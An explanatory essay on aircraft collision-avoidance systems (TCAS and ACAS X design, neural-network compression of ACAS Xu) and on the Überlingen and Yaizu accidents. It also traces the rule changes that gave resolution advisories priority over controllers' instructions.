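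The argument also assumes that A has TCAS II. In most encounters only one aircraft receives an RA, which limits where the argument applies. If A is unequipped and stays at FL 360, B gains 710 ft of separation whether it climbs or descends. The reason to obey is then that TCAS has better information about the relative altitudes. If B had started 300 ft below A, descending would leave 1,010 ft between them, while climbing would take B through A's altitude and leave 410 ft.

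Obeying the RA could even make things worse if the other aircraft is unequipped and is following a controller's instruction to move in the same direction. TCAS then has to detect the movement and change its advice in time. Coordination offers no protection here, so the argument from the table is much stronger when both aircraft are equipped than when only one is.

The table leaves out any later advisories. When both crews obey, TCAS would issue a level-off advisory once the aircraft were 600 ft apart, so they would not normally reach 1,420 ft. When B's crew climbs against its advisory, TCAS might strengthen A's climb. If this happened 20 seconds before the closest point and A's crew responded as assumed, the aircraft would pass about 280 ft apart, provided B kept climbing at 1,500 ft per minute. A reversal at the same moment would increase that distance to about 760 ft, because A would start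 to descend and B's advisory would change to the climb its crew was already flying. The software in use over Überlingen did not provide for a reversal in those circumstances, and version 7.1 later added one.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

ACAS X gives airliner crews the same kinds of vertical advisory as TCAS but chooses them differently. TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and assumes one standard response from the pilot. Its designers added rules for cases in which this prediction goes wrong. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* how they and their colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory replaced most of these rules with a table of numbers.

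The first step is to describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. For vertical advisories, each state in the model has five parts: the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time left until they lose horizontal separation. Combining all the horizontal information into that one time keeps the problem small enough to compute, though the model may still need as many as 10 million states.

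The model gives the probability of moving from each state to the next after each possible advisory. The other aircraft may accelerate up or down at random. The pilot may respond quickly or slowly, and each delay has its own probability.

The designers also assign a very large penalty to a near midair collision, a small one to an RA, and another to strengthening or reversing an RA. Without a penalty for RAs, the system would issue one whenever there was the slightest chance that it might help.

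A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. It first fills in the cost of each final state. One second earlier, it calculates the expected cost of every advisory from the states that might follow, and records the lowest. It repeats this for two seconds earlier, then three, until the table is complete. This method, dynamic programming, uses the following rule:

cost of an advisory now = its immediate cost + the average of the lowest costs in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities

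As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an RA carries a penalty of 10. If the chance of a collision without an RA is 1 in 100, issuing no RA has an expected penalty of 100. If a climb RA cuts that chance to 1 in 1,000, its expected penalty is 20, with 10 for the remaining risk and 10 for the alert, so the system chooses the climb. But if the chance without an RA is only 1 in 2,000, issuing no RA has an expected penalty of 5, which is less than the penalty for any alert, so the system doesn't issue one.

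The full model has too many possible paths to list, but dynamic programming does not need to list them. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of roughly 300 megabytes.

When two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude and there is still time, the best action is sometimes to wait. One may drift up or down over the next few seconds, which would make the right direction clear and might make an RA unnecessary. An early choice might be wrong and need a reversal. TCAS does not include this kind of delay, and the result surprised many people who had worked on the system for years.

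In flight, ACAS X must account for imperfect measurements as well as an uncertain future. It represents the situation as a set of possible states, each with a probability, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate. For instance, the other aircraft might have a 70 per cent chance of being 100 ft above and a 30 per cent chance of being 100 ft below. ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory in both states, averages the two costs weighted by probability, and selects the advisory with the lowest average cost.

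ACAS Xa exchanges the same coordination messages as TCAS II, because aircraft carrying the two systems will use the same airspace for years. When it receives a message not to climb, it adds a very large penalty to every upward advisory. The calculation for a manoeuvre contrary to an advisory is therefore the same whichever of the two systems an airliner carries.

### What the tables change and what they leave to people

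An engineer can read hand-written rules and see why TCAS gave a particular advisory. But the rules interact, and Katz and colleagues note that a small change to one can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so each revision needs extensive analysis. With ACAS X, engineers change the model or the costs and recompute the whole table. Manufacturers can load the new table without rewriting the software.

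The result is optimal only for the model and costs that people specify, so optimisation cannot correct for something the model leaves out. An early version gave 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, though it gave fewer overall. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model did not include parallel approaches, in which two aircraft fly close together on purpose.

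People also decide how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent one collision. The ACAS X team spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting the costs and testing the result, and regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations all had a stake in this trade-off. ACAS X also keeps some rules, such as adding extra costs during flight to discourage descents near the ground. The new design therefore handles uncertainty better and is easier to revise, but it moves much of the human judgement into the model and the costs, where it is harder for a pilot or controller to see.

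The system's advice comes from a calculation on a model that engineers specified, and the table stays fixed until someone installs a new one. The engineers used recorded radar tracks to build realistic test encounters and to tune the design. Some descriptions, including *ACAS X*, an exhibition page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, call this machine learning. That term is misleading if it suggests that the system learned its advice from past encounters or keeps learning in service.

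### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

Xu's table for turns took up more than two gigabytes, too much for most avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, less than three megabytes in all, to imitate it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that such networks performed as well as the table in simulation. Simulations cannot cover every possible input, so for *Reluplex* (2017) researchers built a tool that could prove statements about a network over a whole range of inputs, and tested ten such statements. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain cases where the other aircraft is directly ahead, though some of their other searches ran out of time. Proofs like this cover a single piece of advice, not what happens as the aircraft respond and the advice changes. When Bak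 and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, included the aircraft's motion, they found collisions even with perfect sensors, instant responses to the advice and an intruder flying straight. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the original tables and found that they agreed in only 57 to 70 per cent of the states that called for a turn. Several properties that researchers had proved for some networks were also false for the tables, so a proof about a network is not evidence that it reproduces the table. Boniol and colleagues instead stored the table's decisions exactly, in less than three megabytes for each previous advisory instead of 944, but their version leaves out the costs and so cannot yet handle several intruders at once. Christensen,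 Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, kept the neural network and added a small table of its known errors. Together these gave the correct advice at every point they checked in two simplified systems, but the full Xa and Xu tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

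## What investigators found about the 2002 Überlingen collision

The BFU found that the aircraft collided even though both TCAS units worked as designed. It established this from data recovered from both aircraft's flight and voice recorders and from the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Impact and fire destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's had stored the altitudes and advisories it received from the Boeing. The investigators also had radar data and radio recordings, and they interviewed the controller four times.

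The Tupolev Tu-154M, a Bashkirian Airlines charter flight from Moscow to Barcelona, carried 69 people, most of them children. The Boeing 757 was a DHL cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. At 21:26:36 UTC, the Zurich control centre, which handled this part of the airspace for Germany, approved the Boeing's request to climb to FL 360. The Boeing levelled off there at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later, the Tupolev's crew called Zurich for the first time and reported being at the same level. The two aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart on tracks that crossed at right angles, and the controller did not notice the conflict.

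### One controller at two workstations

Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night. At about 21:15, one went to rest in a lounge, an unofficial practice that management had tolerated for years. The other took charge of all of Zurich's airspace, with an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic.

Technicians had just begun work on reorganising the upper airspace. To do this, they put the radar into a fallback mode, which still showed the aircraft but not the visual short-term conflict alert. The controller did not know the alert was off. It would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before he acted.

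At 21:23 the technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller had at first refused to release them, but agreed when the departing system manager told him that they would be back in about 15 minutes and that he could use a backup system in the meantime.

Then a delayed Airbus A320 appeared, bound for Friedrichshafen. To guide it, the controller had to roll his chair to a second workstation, about ten feet away according to the FAA, with a different radio frequency and a radar picture on a different scale. He also had to tell Friedrichshafen that the Airbus was coming, but the backup telephone was faulty, and he tried seven times without getting through.

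The BFU judged that one controller could normally have handled three aircraft safely. The controller spent longer dealing with the telephone than he had intended, and by the time he realised how bad the problem was, it was too late to fetch his colleague. A technical expert and an extra system manager were in the building to help with the night's work, but nobody had explained their roles to him. The fallback mode required aircraft at the same level to stay 7 nautical miles apart instead of the usual 5. To get the Tupolev 1,000 ft lower before the aircraft reached that limit, he had to give the instruction to descend no later than 21:33:49, but he gave it a minute after that.

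A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger sooner, when his conflict alert went off at 21:33:24. From 21:33:36 his centre tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The callers heard a busy signal at first and later a ringing tone. Zurich's main lines were working again by 21:34:37, but nobody had told the controller there, and he did not answer the last calls.

Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required it to coordinate with the responsible controller first, and it could not reach him. The BFU thought a broadcast would have confused everyone involved and would very probably not have prevented the collision. The investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening on that frequency.

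### The last minute

The Tupolev's crew noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision, when it was about 27 nautical miles away. By 21:34:36 the pilot flying had also seen it through the window and remarked that the display showed no height difference. The Boeing's crew had probably not noticed the Tupolev. At 21:34:30 its copilot handed over the controls and went to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

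The BFU's reconstruction of what followed runs like this:

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a TA |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to FL 350 |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | His message ends and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot questions the descent |
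| 21:35:00 | 32 | An acoustic conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:07 | 25 | The Tupolev's captain reads it back |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | The Boeing receives "Increase descent" |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller gives the Tupolev the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent |
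| 21:35:24 | 8 | The Tupolev receives "Increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

The recorded range fell from 9.94 nautical miles at the TA to 7.11 at the RA 14 seconds later, a closing speed of about 728 knots. At that speed, tau was 49 seconds at the TA and 35 at the RA, close to the thresholds of 48 and 35.

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor in the right-hand seat, whom the BFU regarded as the captain, was preparing the pilot on the left for landings at Barcelona. The regular copilot sat behind them and had no duties on this flight. When the climb advisory sounded, he said, "It says: 'climb'." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," and the copilot asked, "Descend?"

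Six seconds after the RA, the pilot flying pulled the control column back, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. The BFU thought he was only adjusting the descent, though he may have been responding late to the RA or to the copilot. A second later the controller repeated his instruction because the crew had not acknowledged it. The BFU attributes their silence to the disagreement in the cockpit. The repeated instruction ended the discussion, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. When "Increase climb" sounded, the copilot again pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but again nobody acted on it.

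### Why the Tupolev's captain kept descending

The captain had decided to descend before TCAS gave him any advice. His crew had been watching an aircraft at their own level approach for more than a minute when the controller mentioned crossing traffic and told them to descend quickly. This showed that the controller had seen the same problem and had a solution. The captain ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

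The next messages he heard supported his choice. The controller repeated the instruction and then reported the other aircraft at FL 360. The Tupolev was below that level by then, so if the report had been right, a climb would have taken it back towards the traffic. The Boeing was in fact already at about 35,600 ft. Zurich's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and the latest one still showed the Boeing within 100 ft of its assigned level.

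The captain could see why climbing was right only if he knew that TCAS had almost certainly told the other crew to descend. The BFU suggests three possible reasons for his decision to descend, but could not tell which applied. He may not have known that TCAS coordinates its advice, he may have doubted that an RA entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction, or he may have trusted the controller. His company's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, though it also prohibited manoeuvres against an RA.

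The crew's training did little to prepare them for a TCAS event. All except the flight engineer had passed a TCAS course with 40 hours of theory and 8 of practice, but they practiced in an aircraft on the ground because the operator had no simulator with TCAS. According to the airline, the pilots had never faced a TCAS event in flight. Russia did not require the equipment, so they used it only on some international routes. In the first half of 2002, the pilot in the left seat made 12 such flights and the captain made four.

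The Boeing's captain had practised responding to RAs in a simulator a week earlier. The difference between the crews' responses does not show whether this training mattered, because nobody told the Boeing's crew to climb, so they never had to choose between an RA and a controller's instruction. Their simulator exercises had not included such a conflict either.

According to the FAA's account, each crew followed the procedures in which it had been trained. That describes the Boeing's crew reasonably well but only partly fits the Tupolev's, given the prohibition in their manual. Rank also mattered, because the captain was the airline's chief pilot and the copilot, the only person who questioned him, had no official role in the cockpit. The BFU found that the copilot did not press his point hard enough to make the captain reconsider.

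### The traffic at "2 o'clock"

At 21:35:13 the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was at their 2 o'clock position, ahead and to the right, when it was at 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left. The captain looked for it on the right. Nine seconds before the collision he asked where the other aircraft was, and the copilot answered that it was on the left.

RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, a web page from a research group at Bielefeld University, suggests that the error may have made the crew think a third aircraft was nearby that TCAS could not detect. If so, distrusting TCAS would have been quite reasonable. According to the page, the BFU's report confirmed this conjecture. The BFU found that the error confused and distressed the crew, but its three possible reasons for the captain's decision do not include a suspected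 third aircraft. The error came 17 seconds after the RA, when the crew had already chosen to descend, so at most it helps to explain why they did not change their minds.

### The Boeing and the 23-second delay

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the RA sounded, and he began to descend. He could hear Zurich's messages to the Tupolev, but the RA sounded during the last second of the first message, and the BFU thinks he was probably concentrating on the manoeuvre. The copilot hurried back to his seat but probably missed the exchange because he was not yet wearing his headset.

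The Boeing crew told Zurich about their descent 23 seconds after the RA. The BFU considered this delay too long in general but concluded that the crew could not have reported any sooner. The captain was busy flying for the first few seconds, and after that the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency. When it became free, both Boeing pilots started to speak at once, which made the beginning of the message unintelligible. The rest coincided with a call from the Airbus, which the controller was handling at the other workstation.

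The controller did not hear the report. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, concluded that he had solved the problem, and turned to the Airbus, whose crew had already called him twice. The BFU doubted that he could have worked out a safe instruction in the 13 seconds left, even if he had heard the report. It also doubted that the acoustic alert would have helped, since it would only have warned him of a conflict he thought he had resolved. An earlier report might have been more useful, and the BFU recommended developing a system that sends RAs to controllers automatically.

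Seeing the other aircraft did not help either crew. The night was clear but moonless, and the pilots had no reference for judging height or distance. When the RAs sounded, each aircraft looked about as wide to the other crew as a 2 mm object held a metre away. Eight seconds before the collision, the equivalent width was still only about 10 mm. In the last two seconds, the Boeing's captain pushed his control column fully forward and the Tupolev's pilot pulled his back, which were the directions TCAS had given 36 seconds before the collision.

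### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. The version of TCAS on both aircraft, version 7, allowed this only if several conditions were met:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first RA, and at least four remained before the closest point.
- The predicted vertical distance at the closest point was more than 100 ft in the new direction, and greater than in the original one.
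- The aircraft were already more than 100 ft apart in the new direction.

The last condition required the Tupolev to be more than 100 ft below the Boeing. The Tupolev started about 50 ft above the Boeing and descended faster at first, which took it below the Boeing, but apparently not by enough. The TCAS memory stored altitudes in steps of 128 ft, which is too coarse to measure the gap directly. Adding up the recorded vertical speeds gives a gap of roughly 70 ft about 14 seconds before the collision.

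By then the Boeing's crew were obeying the TCAS instruction "Increase descent". Their rate of descent rose to about 2,600 ft per minute, faster than the Tupolev's, so the gap between the two aircraft began to close again.

The designers had kept reversals rare to preserve pilots' trust in TCAS. But the 100 ft condition failed when a reversal was most needed, with one crew obeying TCAS, the other doing the opposite, and both aircraft descending at almost the same altitude.

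Engineers had developed a remedy before the accident, a software change called CP 112. EUROCONTROL's specialists replayed the encounter with this change and found that TCAS would have issued a reversal. According to the BFU, this would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The Tupolev's new advisory would have been to descend, which its crew were already doing.

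### What would have happened if both crews had obeyed

EUROCONTROL also ran three simulations of the encounter with the original software, using three sources of data and two analysis tools. The simulations confirmed that both units had issued their advisories as designed and showed that the first RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart vertically if both crews had followed them accurately. This is strong evidence about the advice, because the positions and speeds came from recordings of the real flights and only the crews' compliance was assumed.

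The BFU states that the controller's instruction, too, would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The altitudes support this. The Tupolev was at 34,890 ft when its path crossed the Boeing's, so it would have passed about 1,100 ft beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at FL 360.

The collision proves that two instructions, each adequate alone, can be fatal when combined, and that the reversal rules had a gap. It does not prove that pilots should prefer TCAS to the controller, because these two aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had ignored TCAS. The reason to prefer TCAS is its fresher data and its coordination with the other aircraft, both of which the controller's instruction lacked. One accident also cannot show how often crews receive contradictory instructions.

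### Causes and objections

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller did not notice the approaching loss of separation in time, so his instruction to descend came too late to prevent it. The Tupolev's crew followed that instruction and kept descending after TCAS had told them to climb.

The investigators also identified three systemic causes. The rules and instructions for using TCAS were incomplete, inconsistent and partly contradictory. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, did not ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night. They had also for years tolerated one controller working while the other rested.

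The BFU did not question the controller's general competence. He had been involved in another loss of separation in May 2001, also while working alone, and the BFU treated this as evidence of a weakness in the system. FlightGlobal reported that Skyguide received the most criticism and accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. By then, Skyguide used three controllers for the work that one had been doing. In February 2004, three months before the report came out, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the controller at his home near Zurich.

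Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for EUROCONTROL, compared the BFU's causes with its 19 recommendations and found that they did not fully match. The BFU recommended better planning of maintenance and a telephone system that reroutes calls when the main lines fail, but its list of causes includes neither problem. Johnson also thought the BFU said too little about how a control centre should assess the risks before such maintenance. The criticism is fair, because the maintenance had removed the visual alert and the main telephone lines on the same night. The BFU did find that Skyguide's safety department had not known about the work and so could not assess it.

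Three of the states involved submitted statements of disagreement, which the BFU published as an appendix. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, largely accepted the findings but wanted more emphasis on Skyguide's management and less on individuals. It also criticised the teamwork in the Tupolev's cockpit.

Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev had gone about 110 ft below its assigned level and was still descending, and argued that this was a further cause. Levelling off at FL 350 might have prevented the collision, but the Boeing was descending through the same level, so the aircraft would have missed each other only by luck, with about 100 ft between them.

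Russia argued that its crew could not have obeyed the climb advisory, because they were already at about 35,500 ft and the controller had wrongly told them the other aircraft was above them. This describes the situation at about 21:35:15 quite well, but it does not explain the crew's first decision, because the TCAS record shows the Tupolev was still at about 36,000 ft when the climb advisory began.

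Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision, since they could hear Zurich telling the Tupolev to descend. The controller gave that instruction twice, and it did reach the Boeing's cockpit. But to use it, the captain would have had to work out within a few seconds that the Tupolev was the aircraft on his display and that its crew was disregarding TCAS. He would then have had to climb against his own RA, which his company's manual prohibited.

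## How resolution advisories came to outrank controllers' instructions

The manuals of both airlines in the Überlingen collision prohibited manoeuvres against an RA. In July 2002, however, no binding international rule specified what a pilot should do when an RA and a controller's instruction disagreed. Some regulators had given clear guidance, but it did not apply to every crew, and other documents seemed to give priority to the controller's instruction.

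### The rules in July 2002

ICAO sets standards in numbered annexes to its founding treaty and publishes more detailed procedures in separate volumes, including PANS-OPS for pilots and PANS-ATM for controllers. National authorities, manufacturers and airlines draw on these for their own rules and manuals. The BFU compared the texts in force at the time of the collision. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission made a similar comparison after two airliners nearly collided off the Japanese coast in 2001.

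| Document | Guidance in July 2002 | Priority if RA and controller disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2 (rules of the air) | A pilot with right of way must still do what "will best avert collision", which may include following an RA | Not covered |
| ICAO Annex 10 (technical standards) | Manoeuvres opposite to an RA may reduce separation "and therefore must be avoided" | Not covered |
| PANS-OPS | RAs assist pilots, who keep their "best judgement and full authority" | Not covered |
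| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, but pilots must not delay or modify their response to an RA | RA |
| Tupolev flight manual | Looking out and obeying controllers are the main protection, and TCAS is an additional aid | Controller |
| European guidance (1998) | Follow the RA if a controller gives a conflicting instruction | RA |
| FAA circular (2001) | Respond to an RA immediately unless that is unsafe or the crew definitely has the other aircraft in sight | RA |

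The clearest texts did not bind the crews over Überlingen. The European guidance came from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of national regulators to which neither Russia nor Bahrain belonged. The FAA's circular had no legal force for either aircraft, although the Boeing's operator based its training programme on it.

ICAO's warning against contrary manoeuvres was clear enough, but it appeared in Annex 10, which the BFU thought was the wrong place because the annex consists mainly of technical specifications. The Japanese commission added that this part of the annex was only guidance and that few pilots would have a reason to read it. PANS-OPS was the natural place for such a warning, but that document left pilots to decide how to respond to an advisory. The BFU objected that the design of TCAS does not allow this freedom.

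The word "backup" in the manufacturer's guide could mean that TCAS ranks below the controller, or that TCAS takes over once the controller's separation has failed. The guide's detailed instructions fit the second meaning, but the BFU thought readers could take the word in the first sense.

PANS-ATM gave controllers a firmer rule. Once a pilot reported a manoeuvre in response to an RA, the controller could not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reported returning to the clearance. Before the pilot reported a manoeuvre, the controller had to treat the aircraft exactly like one without TCAS. A controller could therefore order a descent during an unreported climb RA and still be following the rules.

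### The near-collision off Yaizu

Two Japan Airlines aircraft had come close to the same kind of accident 17 months before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001, flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing out of Tokyo towards FL 390. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 on board, was cruising towards Tokyo at FL 370. A trainee was controlling both aircraft under supervision.

The trainee had answered the DC-10's first call about six minutes before the conflict became apparent, while he was trying to contact a third aircraft flying at the level the 747 was climbing to. When traffic eased, the supervisor went over the trainee's earlier work with him, and both of them forgot the DC-10.

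A ground conflict alert should have warned the controllers three minutes before the aircraft lost separation. But the software did not allow for turns, and the 747 was turning left near the town of Yaizu. The alert came two and a half minutes late, less than a minute before the aircraft passed each other.

The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number by mistake. The 747's crew read the instruction back, and neither controller noticed the error. Two seconds after the trainee finished speaking, TCAS issued a descend advisory to the DC-10 and, a second later, a climb advisory to the 747. The trainee's instruction would have agreed with TCAS if he had given the right flight number.

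The 747's captain had already reduced power and begun to lower the nose. The recording of the crew's reply also picked up the synthetic voice calling "Climb, climb, climb". He kept descending because he believed that the controller knew about all the traffic and wanted the 747 to pass underneath, because he could see the DC-10, and because he feared that pulling up at 37,000 ft with so little thrust would stall the aircraft. Three other pilots were in the cockpit, but the commission found that none of them clearly advised him to follow the RA.

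The controllers gave four more instructions in the next half-minute, none of which had any effect. The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn, but its crew did not answer. The supervisor then took over and told "flight 957" to descend, but there was no such flight in the area. Finally, she told the 747 to climb, which matched its RA, but its crew did not answer either. Neither controller knew that TCAS had given any advice.

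The two aircraft descended together for about 1,500 ft. The DC-10's crew were obeying their RA, which had strengthened to "Increase descent". In the last few seconds they pulled up, while the 747's captain pushed his aircraft's nose down to nearly 11 degrees below the horizon and passed underneath.

Press reports put the distance at 10 m, a figure Jeziorski gave in an early account for FlightGlobal and Fullbrook (2002) repeated after the investigation. It probably comes from the 747 captain's report, in which he estimated the vertical gap at about 10 m. The commission used radar and TCAS data to calculate a distance of 135 m, give or take 30 m, with a height difference of about 130 ft (40 m), which means the aircraft were about 420 ft apart horizontally. That height difference is just above the 100 ft limit for an NMAC, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule one out.

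The early account also undercounted the injured, giving 30 when the final count was 100. All were on the 747, and nine were seriously hurt. The seat belt signs were off and the cabin crew had just begun serving drinks. The captain's last push threw people and trolleys upwards, and one trolley went through the ceiling. Following the RA would have required a much gentler manoeuvre.

The airline's manuals had not prepared the captain well. One told pilots to obey an RA unless they considered it unsafe, but did not explain when it might be. The warning against manoeuvring contrary to an RA was in the aircraft's official flight manual, which crews seldom consulted, and not in the manuals they normally used. The 747's operating manual allowed pilots to depart from their clearance to follow an RA, but did not tell them to choose the RA over a controller's conflicting instruction.

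The commission completed its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen. It asked ICAO to state that, except in a few circumstances, pilots should always comply with an RA, particularly when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. It also wanted ICAO to explain in PANS-OPS the danger of manoeuvring against an RA, and to tell pilots there to report an RA before the conflict was over. The DC-10's crew had reported theirs only after the two aircraft had passed each other, and the existing wording could be read as permitting that.

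### The 2003 amendment and the present rules

On 1 October 2002, before it had finished its investigation, the BFU recommended that ICAO change Annex 2, Annex 6 and PANS-OPS to require pilots to follow RAs, according to the *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*.

ICAO amended PANS-OPS in November 2003. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a EUROCONTROL safety notice, quotes the new duty to "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. In May 2004 the BFU asked ICAO for further clarification and for consistent responses from everyone using the equipment. It also asked the FAA to have the manufacturer reword its guide.

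Under current ICAO procedures, a pilot who receives an RA must follow it immediately, must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and must tell the controller about any departure from the clearance as soon as workload permits. European Union law imposes the same duties. US federal regulations allow a pilot to depart from a clearance in response to an RA, but the instruction to follow the RA comes from FAA guidance and airline procedures.

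Once a pilot has reported a resolution advisory (RA), ICAO and European rules forbid the controller to try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "Clear of conflict". The FAA's narrower rule forbids its controllers only to give instructions that contradict an RA they know about.

An RA also changes who is responsible for separation. Under the 2002 PANS-ATM, once an aircraft left its clearance to follow an RA, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that its manoeuvre directly affected. Today a pilot's report of an RA has the same effect, even if the aircraft has not yet left its clearance. For a short time nobody is responsible for standard separation. The pilot's task is to avoid a collision, not to keep 1,000 ft from other traffic, which would be impossible from the cockpit.

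The controller becomes responsible again in one of two ways:

- The crew reports that the aircraft is back on its clearance, and the controller acknowledges the report.
- The crew reports that the aircraft is returning to its clearance, the controller acknowledges this and issues a different clearance, and the crew acknowledges the new one.

A controller's responsibility for separation can end without a radio exchange, although both ways of resuming it require one. The Boeing over Überlingen began to leave FL 360 within seconds of its resolution advisory (RA). On a literal reading of the 2002 text, the Zurich controller's responsibility for separating it from the Tupolev ended about half a minute before the collision. He did not know this and went on instructing the Tupolev's crew. Even after the amendment, a controller who has not heard about an RA may give a contrary instruction in good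 faith, and the rule relies on the pilot to disregard it.

The main exception is when following a resolution advisory would endanger the aircraft, so stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority over advisories. An aircraft that is about to stall cannot safely follow a climb advisory, and TCAS has no data on the terrain below.

In 2002, German, British, European and American guidance all made another exception, allowing pilots to disregard an RA in some circumstances if they could see the other aircraft. The ACAS II Bulletin now tells pilots to follow the RA even if they believe they have the traffic in sight. The Yaizu case supports this advice. The crews had watched each other's aircraft in excellent visibility, but the investigators found it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's vertical movement by eye at high speed and altitude until it is very close.

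### Why the RA has priority

One reason to obey an RA is that TCAS has more recent altitude data than the controller and coordinates its advice with the other aircraft. There is also little time for discussion. In the Yaizu recordings, the controllers gave five instructions in 38 seconds. One went to the wrong aircraft, one to a flight that was not there, and three received no answer. The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission concluded that voice communication becomes less reliable in this kind of emergency. Pilots and controllers would have to use the same radio channel to discuss which advice to follow.

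The two crews cannot consult each other either, so each has to rely on what the other will do. Drivers meeting on a narrow road have the same problem, and keeping left or keeping right would work as long as they all follow the same rule. Telling pilots to use their best judgement does not solve this, because two competent captains with different information may reach different conclusions. The 747's captain and the DC-10's crew each had sensible reasons to descend, but it was dangerous for both aircraft to do so.

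Disobeying a necessary RA is also generally more dangerous than following an unnecessary one. A crew that follows an unnecessary RA usually makes a gentle climb or descent and then returns to its level, although it may come into conflict with a third aircraft. A crew that flies against a necessary RA can cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre. A pilot with only a few seconds to judge whether an RA is necessary therefore has good reason to obey it.

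### Objections to strict priority

PANS-OPS had left the decision to captains because they are responsible for the aircraft and may have information that TCAS lacks. The BFU agreed that in principle the pilot should have the final say, but argued that in practice the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS provides. The BFU's argument is convincing for the other aircraft's altitude and vertical speed, which TCAS measures better than a pilot can by eye, but less convincing for the pilot's own aircraft, because the crew may know about a failing engine or damaged controls that TCAS does not take into account. The present rule reflects this difference fairly well, since its main exception concerns the safety of the pilot's own aircraft.

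Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University who wrote the RVS page on Überlingen, raises a harder objection. He has argued that the accident exposed many problems in the design and use of TCAS. TCAS bases an RA only on aircraft it can detect. Ladkin suggests that the controller's mistaken "2 o'clock" report made the Tupolev's crew suspect a third aircraft at FL 360. If so, they had reason to distrust the climb advisory, however well they understood coordination. The Tupolev was by then several hundred feet below that level, and a climb would have taken it back towards the suspected aircraft.

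The controller's message came too late to explain the decision to descend, and even if there had been a third aircraft, descending would not have been safe. TCAS was still advising a climb because of the aircraft it had detected, so continuing down meant risking a collision with that aircraft to avoid one the crew had only been told about. Levelling off would have been a better compromise. If the crew had started to level off about five seconds after the message, they would have stopped descending near 35,400 ft, and the Boeing, on its recorded path, would have passed roughly 500 ft below them.

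Ladkin's objection still applies when a controller can see an aircraft that has no working transponder, because the controller's instruction may then be right and the RA wrong. The RA takes priority despite this risk because a crew cannot quickly tell such a case from a controller's mistake, such as the one made over Überlingen.

An RA can also be wrong because a transponder reports a false altitude. Following the controller instead would not usually help, because the altitude on the controller's screen comes from the same transponder.

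The DC-10's escape off Yaizu complicates the case for always obeying an RA. Its crew followed their RA for about half a minute and still nearly hit the 747. They then pulled up while TCAS was calling for a faster descent, which probably increased the gap, since they passed above the 747. But they could see the other aircraft clearly and were close enough to judge its movement, and the 747's captain happened to push down at the same moment. The crews over Überlingen also made a last attempt to avoid each other, but it came too late.

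A better remedy is for TCAS to change its advice when one crew disobeys, so that the other crew does not have to choose between following the rule and trusting what it sees. Both Japanese aircraft had software version 6.04a, which could not reverse a resolution advisory in an encounter like this one, but version 7.1 can, according to the ACAS II Bulletin.

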